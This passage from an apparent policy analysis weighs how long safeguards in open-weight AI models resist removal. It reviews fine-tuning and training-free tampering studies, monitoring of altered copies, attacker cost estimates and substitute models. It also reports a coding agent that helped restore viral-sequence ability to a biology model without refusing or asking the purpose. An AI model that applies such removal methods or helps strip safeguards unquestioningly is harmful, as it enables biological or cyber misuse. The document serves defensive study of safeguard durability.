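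A fingerprint shows where a model came from, but not whether its safeguard is intact. A law firm's harmless contract-drafting model would have the same fingerprint as a copy that helps with weapons, so the monitor still has to test the copy's behaviour. Extensive retraining may also weaken the fingerprint, and someone could train a different model on the original's answers, which would pass on some of its ability without copying any weights. As with seals, the system for reading the evidence needs protection. If the secret question leaks, an attacker can train the model not to give the expected answer, or train an unrelated model to give it.

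In a provenance record, developers state which model a copy derives from, who changed it and how, ideally with a digital signature at each stage. A hosting site could require such a record before it lists a model, and a company could refuse to install models without one. This would make altered copies harder to find and easier to trace when their makers cooperate. But a signature proves only who made a statement, not that it is true. A missing record also doesn't prove much as long as many legitimate developers don't keep them.

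Johnston's advice on seals suggests a way to assess all of these methods. Inspectors improve by practising on attacked seals. A developer could similarly give its monitors copies with known alterations, mixed in with harmless copies, and count how many of the altered ones they identify. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether a year with no detections means that there were no altered copies or that the monitors missed them.

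Suppose that such tests show an 80 per cent chance of finding a public altered copy within a month, and that the developer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that one exists. If the monitors find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 1/6

or about 17 per cent. For a private copy that the monitors have no chance of seeing, the same month of silence leaves the estimate at 50 per cent. A developer that reports finding no altered copies has therefore given some evidence about the general public's access and almost none about a capable group that keeps its work secret.

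### What a discovery can earn in a release decision

When monitors find a working copy without the safeguard, the developer learns that the delay has ended. It can't withdraw the original, and unlike the owner of a stolen key, it can't change the lock. Others have to respond. For instance, companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA could do so more strictly once warned.

The important delay is between publication of the altered copy and the start of that response. If monitors search every week, take two days to test what they find, and alert companies that need five days to tighten their screening, the gap could last 14 days. If the companies first have to agree on what to do and fund it, the gap could last months. Searching daily would shorten the first gap to 8 days but would hardly affect the second.

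Monitoring is most useful when defenders could start a measure quickly but can't sustain it permanently. If they can sustain it, they should start it before the release and won't need a warning. If the measure takes a year to build, a warning on the day the safeguard fails comes far too late.

A decision-maker could give some credit for monitoring if the developer has tested how reliably the monitors find altered copies and has named in advance who will receive the warning, what they will do and how soon they can do it. The credit should be for reducing harm after the safeguard fails, since monitoring doesn't make the safeguard harder to remove. If nobody is ready to respond, finding an altered copy comes too late to help with the model already released, but knowing how long its safeguard lasted would help the developer decide how far to trust a similar safeguard in the next model.

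## How long built-in safeguards have lasted in tests

Most of the evidence on how long built-in safeguards last comes from researchers who try to remove them. They set a limit on the attack, usually a number of fine-tuning steps, and then measure how much of the dangerous ability or behaviour has returned. They also have to measure the model's ordinary abilities, because a developer could block every dangerous answer by ruining the model, and an attacker who ruins the model while removing a safeguard gains little.

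Researchers generally avoid testing with real weapons instructions. To measure a model's knowledge, many use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions themselves are harmless, but answering them takes expertise close to what dangerous work requires. Each has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25 per cent right. To measure a model's willingness to help with harmful requests, researchers often use StrongREJECT, a program that scores the model's answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they would be to the person asking.

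Ordinary safeguards do badly in these tests. Casper and colleagues write that even the leading methods applied after a model's main training have consistently failed within dozens of steps. Tse and colleagues mention unlearning methods that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

### TAR and the claim of hundreds of steps

TAR, the 2024 method in which the training program repeatedly plays the attacker, was an attempt to last much longer. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They added an ordinary safeguard, then trained the model for 750 rounds against simulated attacks of 64 steps each. Finally they tried up to 26 different attacks on the result, most of them 500 steps long. The percentages of correct answers were:

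| Subject | Dangerous subject, no safeguard | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, after attack (average) | Other subjects, no safeguard | Other subjects, with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

After the attacks, the model protected by TAR still scored close to chance in chemistry and hacking and not far above it in biology. With the best of the rival methods, the biology score rose back to 61.3 per cent. But TAR also lowered the model's scores in other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It held up less well against kinds of fine-tuning that the simulations hadn't covered, which the averages in the table don't show. The worst result matters more than the average because an attacker needs only one method that works.

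TAR helped less when the aim was to preserve refusals. Averaged across five attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Tamirisa and colleagues claimed in an early version of their paper that TAR could withstand thousands of steps. In the version they published in 2025, they claim "hundreds of steps". Even that depends on the details of the attack, since Qi and co-authors overturned some of the original conclusions by changing things as minor as the random seed.

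Later tests found a larger loss of ordinary ability. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released TAR model scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder general exam, against roughly 45 per cent for the same Llama model without TAR. About eight points of the gap came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, combined safety and ability in one score. They attacked eleven models for 500 steps, tested them every 100 steps, and calculated

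score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

where t is the number of steps so far, safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They then took the area under this curve for the whole attack. This rewards delay in a way that a single test at the end does not. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then fails will score better than one that fails after 50, even if the two are equally dangerous at step 500.

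TAR came last in the ranking, with a score of 0.145, while an undefended Llama model of the same size scored 0.316. During the attack, the TAR model got about 92 per cent of the dangerous questions wrong but only 14 per cent of the ordinary ones right. Guessing would get 75 per cent of the dangerous questions wrong, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Such a model would be of little use to attackers or anyone else, and a developer would have little reason to release it. The other differences in the ranking are harder to interpret because the researchers used only 100 questions per test. A Llama model with a different defence scored 0.321, practically the same as the undefended one.

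### Filtered training data and 10,000 steps

The safeguard that has lasted longest in tests so far comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study in which O'Brien and colleagues removed weapons-related biology from the training data. They trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and trained an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data for comparison. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents in the main training phase and slightly more in a shorter final phase.

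Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original WMDP biology questions. Before using the test, the researchers therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model doesn't see the options and the testers compare the probabilities it assigns to the answers.

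| Training data | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strictest filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

With the options hidden, the filtered model did no better than guessing. On the general tests, it scored about half a percentage point lower than the unfiltered model, but some of the other filtered models scored slightly higher, so the filtering probably had little effect on ordinary ability.

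O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific papers. They went through the papers twice, which took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted at the end, after more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the earlier methods had withstood. The team knew of no comparable study that had used so many steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text.

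Filtering offers much less protection when the user supplies the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract. But every defence the researchers had tried failed when they combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

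O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. That seems right for a single fact in a short abstract, but less convincing for a model that can explain and combine dozens of papers that the user wouldn't understand alone.

The models were also weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 per cent on the original biology test, and they didn't train any of the models to hold a conversation. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing biology from neighbouring subjects, or learn it faster from the same papers. The researchers tried to strengthen the protection by adding deliberately false biology to the training data, but this didn't clearly help and often raised the test scores. They describe their attacks as a lower bound on what a determined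 attacker could do.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Studies of safeguards usually differ in their models, attacks and scoring, so their results are hard to compare. In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench, which applies the same set of attacks to every model. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. The nine kinds of tampering included fine-tuning on harmless data, which a well-meaning company might do, deliberate training on harmful examples, and interference with the model's internal calculations.

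For each combination of model and attack, the team made 40 attempts with different settings and chose the one with the highest StrongREJECT score that did not reduce the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10 per cent. Without this limit, the highest-scoring attempt might have produced a model that complies with every request but can't do much. When the team ignored the limit, one attack cut the accuracy of the Chinese model Qwen3-8B from 59 to 18 per cent.

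At least one attack succeeded on every model, and the worst score for each was above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Of the five defended versions, only two showed any benefit:

- CRL, a relative of circuit breaking, reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Against malicious attacks it made no difference, with an average of 0.85 either way.
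- TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but this was the model that scored only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before anyone attacked it.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences and applied each to three models. On two of the models, four of the defences changed the average score after malicious attacks by at most 0.04. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40 per cent to below 10 and still let harmful behaviour return. TAR lowered that average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

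Defences did better against a weak attacker. In another experiment, the team limited the attack to 64 steps and made only a small share of the training data harmful. A defence called Booster, tuned for this attack, reduced the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on one of the Llama models it reduced the score only to 0.41. Against the full attack, scores with the same tuned defences were at least 0.82. A safeguard could therefore deserve some credit for stopping accidents and half-hearted attempts, even though it hardly affects a determined attacker.

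Larger models were no safer in the few tests the team ran. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for 8-billion-parameter models from the same families under the same attack. The team tested only safeguards that make a model refuse, so the results don't contradict the success of data filtering.

Papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have found resistance to several hundred at best. Casper and colleagues noticed this pattern in earlier work, and Hossain and colleagues cite it. Part of the explanation may be that the inventors of a defence stop attacking it too soon.

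### Why resistance fades as training continues

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested how well six published defences hold up when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied each defence to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the defended models on 9,000 harmful examples. Each run went through the examples three times, for a total of 3,375 steps. They repeated the attack at three training speeds, which gave 72 runs on defended models, and attacked undefended models in the same way for comparison.

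In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end of training than at release, and the average StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372. At the fastest training speed, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version. In most runs, the score rose during the first pass through the examples, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. Many of these defences may therefore have caused little delay, even at the start.

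Attacking the safeguard weakened the model in some tests but not in others. With one defence on Llama-2-7B, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while the model's accuracy on general questions improved from 45 to 54 per cent. With another defence on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, and accuracy dropped from 46 to 26 per cent, so an attacker might not want the resulting model.

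One defence, VAA, did hold, keeping the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B at or below 0.069 throughout the attack at every training speed. But the defended model was only 43 per cent accurate before the attack, compared with 66 per cent for the ordinary Zephyr, and VAA failed on other models. Zloczower and colleagues also note that three passes through 9,000 examples is a limited attack, so a longer one might still succeed.

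They attribute the general pattern to how developers build these defences. They surveyed fifteen and found that each one prepares the model for a limited attack. TAR and several others simulate that attack during training. If the simulation lasts 64 steps, the training accounts only for the model's condition up to step 64. The protection may last longer, as it did in TAR's own 500-step tests, but the training does not ensure this.

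Other defences have different limits. Some train the model to stay safe when its weights or internal signals change by no more than a set amount, but sustained fine-tuning can eventually exceed that amount. Others disrupt how the model processes harmful requests internally, but further training can restore that processing. A few try to link harmful behaviour to useful abilities, so that an attacker who restores the harmful behaviour destroys the useful abilities. That link also comes from training, and more training can weaken it.

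The attacker also moves last. However many steps a developer prepares for, the attacker can see the released model and choose a longer attack. A result such as "safe after 500 steps" therefore supports a claim about only 500 steps of that attack. A developer who wants credit for more has to keep testing until the safeguard fails or the cost becomes prohibitive.

Zloczower and colleagues used only one collection of harmful examples and one random seed, and they tested none of the defences that scramble internal signals. They also planned the training schedule around the full 3,375 steps, so an attacker who planned a shorter run might succeed sooner than their curves suggest.

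### Tampering that needs no training

The tests so far have all involved fine-tuning, but someone who runs a model on their own computer may not need it to get around the safeguards. They control all the text the model receives and can alter its calculations while it runs, without changing the weights.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines attacks of this kind on three small models with 9, 1.7 and 1 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on data designed for safety, and the smallest had a safeguard meant to damage the model if anyone fine-tuned it for harmful purposes. The attacks substantially increased the rate of harmful responses and required fewer resources than fine-tuning. They did not trigger the smallest model's safeguard because they involve no fine-tuning.

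Attacks without training don't always work as well. In TamperBench, the attack that interfered with a model's internal calculations had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A similar attack on the filtered biology models raised their scores when the answer options were shown but not when they were hidden. These methods can bring out willingness or knowledge that a model already has, but not biology it never learned, unless the attacker also supplies the information.

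For a release decision, a safeguard's durability is the time it takes to defeat it by the fastest method. If a safeguard withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning but can be defeated in an afternoon without any training, it delays removal by only an afternoon.

### What 10,000 steps cost

The *Deep Ignorance* result is the easiest to convert into hours and money, because O'Brien and colleagues report the equipment and the time. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, which are specialised processors for AI made by Nvidia. That comes to

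2 processors × 17 hours = 34 processor-hours

If renting one of these processors costs $4 an hour, the 10,000 steps cost $136. At prices from $2 to $10 an hour, they cost between $68 and $340. Each step takes about six seconds, so the 500 steps of a typical TAR test would take 51 minutes and cost about $7 at $4 an hour. The few dozen steps that defeat many ordinary safeguards would take about five minutes.

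Training one of the filtered models took about 15,632 processor-hours on slightly older equipment, so the attack used roughly 0.2 per cent of the original computing time. An attacker could run it for many times longer and still use far less computing time than training a new model would take.

A larger model would cost more to attack. Training takes roughly 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The same run on a model ten times as large would therefore need about ten times the computing and cost about $1,360. A private individual could still afford that.

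These figures cover a single run by someone who already knows what to do and has the data. A more realistic budget for a small team might look like this:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 40 attempts at $136 each, as many as TamperBench allows for each attack | $5,440 |
| Engineer | 80 hours at $100 an hour | $8,000 |
| Training data | Collecting and checking specialist documents | $50,000 |
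| Total | | $63,440 |

The data accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total cost and is the most uncertain item. O'Brien and colleagues report that creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable data. Dangerous material would probably be harder to collect than this harmless substitute, and the team would need a biologist to judge it. An attacker who finds a ready-made collection would spend $13,440 in total, and one who also has a proven method would need only the $136 for computing.

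The filtered models withstood the attack, so even this doesn't measure the effort needed to remove the safeguard. Removal might take much more effort, or less if somebody finds a better method.

A safeguard based on refusal is much easier to attack. The model already has the knowledge, so the attacker needs only examples of the desired behaviour and no expertise in biology. Zloczower and colleagues took their examples from a public collection. The attacker still needs someone who can run fine-tuning, a common skill among software engineers who work with AI. At the other extreme, a developer can use its own staff and equipment for the attack, as OpenAI did in its worst-case study of gpt-oss.

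The calendar time depends largely on how many processors the attacker rents. The team's 40 attempts would take 680 hours, or just over 28 days, if it made them one after another on two processors, but only 17 hours if it made them all at once on 80, at the same cost. A developer could therefore truthfully describe the work as a month of computing even though a well-organised attacker could finish it overnight.

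### Why steps are a poor unit for policy

If a regulator gave credit to safeguards that withstand 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the amount of fine-tuning required would depend on the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes at each step. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies in which the largest batch ranged from 1 example to 128. An attack of 3,000 steps with one example per step covers 3,000 examples, while an attack of 500 steps with 128 examples per step covers 64,000, more than twenty times as many. A developer who wanted to pass the test could therefore choose small batches.

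Counting tokens instead would solve only part of the problem. Training three times on the same 9,000 examples is different from training once on 27,000 examples, even if the number of tokens is the same. Token counts also don't measure total compute, since a larger model needs more compute per token.

Extra steps also add very little difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues observe that anyone who can carry out 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power, software and skill to carry out thousands more. The hard part comes earlier, when the attacker has to learn the method, set up the equipment and obtain the data. Going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 would cost about $120 more at the prices above. That would hardly discourage anyone who had got that far, even though the safeguard would appear ten times better.

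A summary could also report "800 steps" without saying whether the safeguard failed or the test ended first. If the safeguard failed at step 800, the researchers have measured how long it lasted under that attack, but if they stopped there with the safeguard intact, they know only that it lasts at least that long. The two results need different treatment.

For the filtered biology models, the strongest case for credit depends on how hard the missing data is to obtain. A developer could support it by showing that the necessary documents are scarce, that assembling them takes expert work, and that a model trained on the easily available ones doesn't recover the ability. The credit would have to fall if someone published a suitable collection, even though the number of steps the model had withstood would be the same.

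## How long a delay lasts once anyone may try to remove the safeguard

Once one attacker removes a model's safeguard and publishes the result, everyone can use it. The delay therefore lasts only until the fastest attacker willing to share the unprotected model finishes, whereas a test usually measures how long one team needed.

### The first success among many

Suppose that n groups start on the day of release and work independently. Each needs at least s weeks to set up the attack and run it, and then a further random time that averages m weeks. The simplest assumption is that a group that hasn't succeeded yet has the same chance of succeeding in every week that follows. Statisticians call such a waiting time exponential. The probability that a particular group is still working t weeks after the minimum is e^(−t/m). To get the probability that all n groups are still working, multiply this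 by itself n times, which gives e^(−nt/m). That is another exponential waiting time, with an average of m/n instead of m. On average, the first success therefore comes after

s + m/n

weeks. If the average group needs two years beyond the minimum (m = 104) and 50 groups try, m/n is 104 ÷ 50 = 2.08. A safeguard that would occupy a typical group for two years lasts about two weeks plus s. Each group has only a 2 per cent chance of succeeding in those two weeks, but the chance that at least one of them does is 63 per cent.

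| Groups trying | Average wait for the first success, beyond s |
|---|---|
| 1 | 104 weeks |
| 5 | 21 weeks |
| 10 | 10 weeks |
| 50 | 2 weeks |
| 500 | 1.5 days |

A single test covers very little of the effort that can go into removing a safeguard once anyone may try. If one team attacks a model for four weeks without success, 50 equally good teams will together match its work in about 13 hours.

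Extra attackers shorten the average search time, m/n, but not the fixed time, s. Imagine two safeguards that would each take a single group 104 weeks to remove on average. With the first, s is zero, and the full 104 weeks is searching that depends on luck. With the second, every group must spend 52 weeks on work it can't skip, plus an average of 52 weeks searching. Against 50 groups, the first safeguard lasts about 2 weeks on average and the second about 53. A developer who wants a long delay should look for work that every attacker has to do and can't speed up by adding people or machines. Generating missing data through slow laboratory experiments might qualify. Fine-tuning generally doesn't, since the longest attack in the *Deep Ignorance* tests ran for only 17 hours.

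### Where the formula goes wrong

Real groups aren't independent. They read the same papers and try the same published attacks first, so if those attacks fail, they fail for everyone. Fifty groups with five different ideas between them may succeed little sooner than five groups would, which would raise the average wait from 2 weeks to 21. On the other hand, groups that post their code and partial results help each other, so the first success could come sooner than the formula predicts. It is also possible that no method within anyone's reach works on a particular safeguard, in which case adding attackers doesn't shorten the delay. The developer would get some indication of this after release. With the numbers above and a small s, the chance that none of the 50 groups has succeeded after ten weeks is less than 1 per cent, so if none had, the developer would have good reason to think the safeguard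 was stronger than expected.

Perhaps only a few of the groups that try can succeed. When abilities differ, each group adds 1/m to the weekly chance of a success, where m is the average number of weeks that group needs. A professional team that needs 8 weeks on average therefore counts for as much as 65 amateur groups that need ten years each. A developer would estimate n better by asking how many strong teams have a reason to try than by counting downloads or interested hobbyists.

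Some groups that remove the safeguard also keep their success private. If only 5 of the 50 groups would publish their copies, the first public removal comes after 21 weeks on average, but some group has a working copy after 2 weeks. A criminal gang might keep its copy private because it sells a service based on it, and an intelligence agency would probably say nothing.

Attempts also don't all start on the day of release. A model that offers nothing new may attract no serious attempt for months, while a famous one may attract hundreds on the first weekend. The formula is most useful for checking claims based on how long one team took. It matters less for ordinary refusal training, which Hossain and colleagues overcame in every model they tested, because m is already so small there that even one group would soon succeed.

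### When a substitute arrives first

The useful delay is the shorter of the time to the first public removal and the time to a substitute. Let w be the average wait for a public removal, T the time until a substitute appears, and ignore s. If the removal time is exponential and T is fixed, the average useful delay is

w × (1 − e^(−T/w))

With w at 21 weeks and T at 26, this gives an average useful delay of 15 weeks. That is less than either figure because removal often comes early, and when it would have come late, the substitute cuts the delay short. If the developer makes removal a hundred times harder, the average useful delay rises to just under 26 weeks, a gain of only 11 weeks.

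Most published evidence about T concerns the gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of general ability. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. More recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026 and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

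The gap looks wider on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, deliberately or not. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 is a possible example. Z.ai had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test. Overall, it matched a closed model released six months earlier. CAISI had put another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. The private results are probably the better guide to dangerous abilities, because a good score is no use to an attacker without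 the ability itself.

#### Cyber ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. It also warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 at the longer end of the range.

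A gap in months can hide large differences in reliability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so real targets would be harder, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may be satisfied with one success in ten. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also describes rapid progress combined with lower reliability. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's long-horizon hacking test at the end of 2025. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and Kimi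 K3 followed within months.

#### Biology

There is less direct evidence for biology. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio says closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones, but this seems to refer to general ability. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested how often 52 models refuse dangerous biology questions. The most cautious closed model refused almost all of them, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. A model that already answers such questions can replace a safeguarded one as soon as it has enough knowledge, without anyone having to remove a safeguard.

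It's hard to say when that point comes. A model's scores on a general index may rise while it still lacks some practical detail that the work requires. A substitute also only has to be good enough for the harmful task, not match the safeguarded model in everything. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) makes a similar argument about Chinese AI in general, and urges governments to measure what the systems can do as well as how far they trail American ones.

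#### Which gap applies

The open–closed gap is how long it takes for open-weight models to match a closed model's abilities. A company that publishes the weights of a leading closed model can use this gap as a rough value for T, but should count from when closed models first reached that level. If open models trail by six months and the company has already offered the model as a hosted service for four months, an open-weight substitute is about two months away.

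When a model is only among the best open-weight ones, a substitute may arrive much sooner. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 did better on the hacking tests, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Even if GLM-5.2 had had an unbreakable safeguard against hacking, it would have kept that level of ability from the public for only about six weeks.

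Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight models, so gaps of a few weeks may be common. This gives each developer an excuse not to spend money on a safeguard or accept a weaker model if a rival will soon publish the same ability without one. If every developer reasons this way, substitutes without safeguards will keep appearing. A safeguard would gain much more time if all the developers near the same level adopted it, but one that refused could still undo most of the benefit.

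### Falling costs

A safeguard that works by making removal expensive will weaken over time even if nobody finds a better attack, because computing gets cheaper while the weights stay the same. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The table applies this rate and a slower one to a safeguard that costs a million dollars to remove on the day of release.

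| Annual fall in cost | At release | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $1,000,000 | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| 3-fold | $1,000,000 | $333,000 | $111,000 |

At the faster rate, a private individual could afford to overcome in two years a barrier that only a well-funded organisation could pay to overcome now. At the slower rate, the price would still deter most individuals then. The result therefore depends heavily on the rate, which remains uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found a 24.5-fold fall on one set of mathematics problems and a 3.23-fold fall on another.

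Even a precise benchmark rate would be a rough proxy for the cost of removal. It measures what people pay for answers of a certain quality, and they can switch to a newer, smaller model that gives equally good answers, but an attacker who wants to strip the safeguard from a particular model can't make that model smaller. The price of answers also reflects competition between sellers, which has little to do with the labour or data that an attack requires.

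Training costs are a closer comparison. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. That would be a 20-fold fall in five years, or about 1.8-fold a year. If the cost had fallen 13-fold a year, it would be less than three dollars. AlphaFold 2 also relied on a public collection of protein data that cost about $12 billion to produce, and faster processors don't make such data cheaper to gather.

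Computing was also a small part of the earlier budget for a team attacking a filtered model. If it became 13 times cheaper and nothing else changed, the total would fall by only 8 per cent. But costs can fall more suddenly than an annual rate would imply, for instance if someone publishes suitable training data.

The benchmark rate may be a better guide to how quickly substitutes spread. As smaller models reach the same performance, people need less equipment to run them. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics card lag the leading models by a year or less.

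### AI agents and the skill barrier

A safeguard can also depend on a shortage of people who know how to remove it. AI agents, which write code and carry out long tasks with little supervision, may reduce the need for such people. Righetti and colleagues tested this on Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences instead of text. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans, among others, out of the training data. Lukosiute, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology, asked the agent Claude Code to help restore some of the missing ability through fine-tuning.

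The work took one weekend and cost about $760. Black, an expert, had needed several weeks for a similar result. The agent needed some help and made mistakes, including repeating a data error it had already fixed. It never refused or asked about the purpose of the work. The earlier researchers had withheld their data, so the agent assembled a comparable set from public sources.

The restored ability was modest. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. Median perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44 for viruses in the new training data, but only from 3.60 to 3.09 for viruses the model hadn't seen, a drop that could have been due to chance. The researchers stopped the training while the model was still improving, so a longer run might have given a clearer result. They consider the risk from the modified Evo 2 low because other public models already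 do better.

The comparison with Black's several weeks also shows less than it seems to, because Lukosiute and the agent could use published Evo 2 fine-tuning code that didn't exist when Black did the earlier work. Nobody attempted the same task without an agent, so the study can't separate the agent's contribution from the code's. An AI engineer already has one of the two skills the job requires. The experiment is good evidence that someone with AI skills can now succeed without knowing much of the biology, but weaker evidence that someone with neither skill could.

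Agents still fall short in other kinds of work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six leading models had met the standard the organisation sets for its own employees on real tasks. But an attacker may not need an agent that meets that standard. It is easy to test whether a refusal has been removed, so an agent that fails can keep trying, using some more computing each time. It is much harder to check whether a model's restored knowledge of biology is correct, and an attacker without training may not notice the agent's mistakes.

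Companies that host agents could refuse to help with such work, and Righetti and colleagues recommend that they test for it. This would stop some people, but attackers could use an open-weight agent to modify the better-protected model, removing the agent's own refusals first if necessary. Open-weight agents can already do some specialised work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This is evidence of hacking skill, which may not carry over fully to modifying models.

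Scarce data would remain an obstacle even if agents did all the engineering. Righetti and colleagues think it may be the main obstacle for biological models, and they want governments to restrict access to the most dangerous new datasets. But their experiment suggests that withholding a dataset won't help much if an agent can rebuild it from public records.

Agents would lower m/n by increasing the number of groups able to attempt the removal and reducing the time each group needs. Suppose that 5 groups can do the work today and need 104 weeks on average. The first success then comes after about 21 weeks plus s. If better agents raise the number of groups to 50 and halve the time each needs, the wait falls to about one week plus s. A developer who tested the safeguard only against engineers working without agents would have no warning of this drop, and the weights would already be public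 by the time it happened.

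## What the time gained is worth, by type of attacker and use of the time

When a safeguard keeps a dangerous ability out of circulation for fifteen weeks, the delay may be worth a great deal or nothing. It helps if attackers lose interest while they wait, or if their targets are better defended by the time the attackers get the model.

### How different attackers respond to a wait

Computer games provide an unusually open record of how people behave when a protection only delays them. Publishers build Denuvo software into PC games to stop pirated copies from running. A "crack" is a patch or altered copy of the game that removes this protection. One person's crack works for everyone who downloads it, as does one person's copy of an open-weight model with the safeguards removed.

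Most people who would misuse a model out of curiosity or spite won't work hard to do it, so a delay probably deters them. At the end of 2025, pirates found a way around Denuvo that let people play new games on the first day, but only if they switched off some of Windows' security features. *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* (McNally, 2026) reports that some players took that risk and others didn't. In *The state of PC piracy in 2016* (PC Gamer, 2016), Denuvo said that people on piracy forums often say they bought a game because no crack was available. This is a seller's claim about its own product, but it fits the other evidence. The deterrence ends once someone publicly releases a version of the model with the safeguards removed, because curious or spiteful users then only have to download it.

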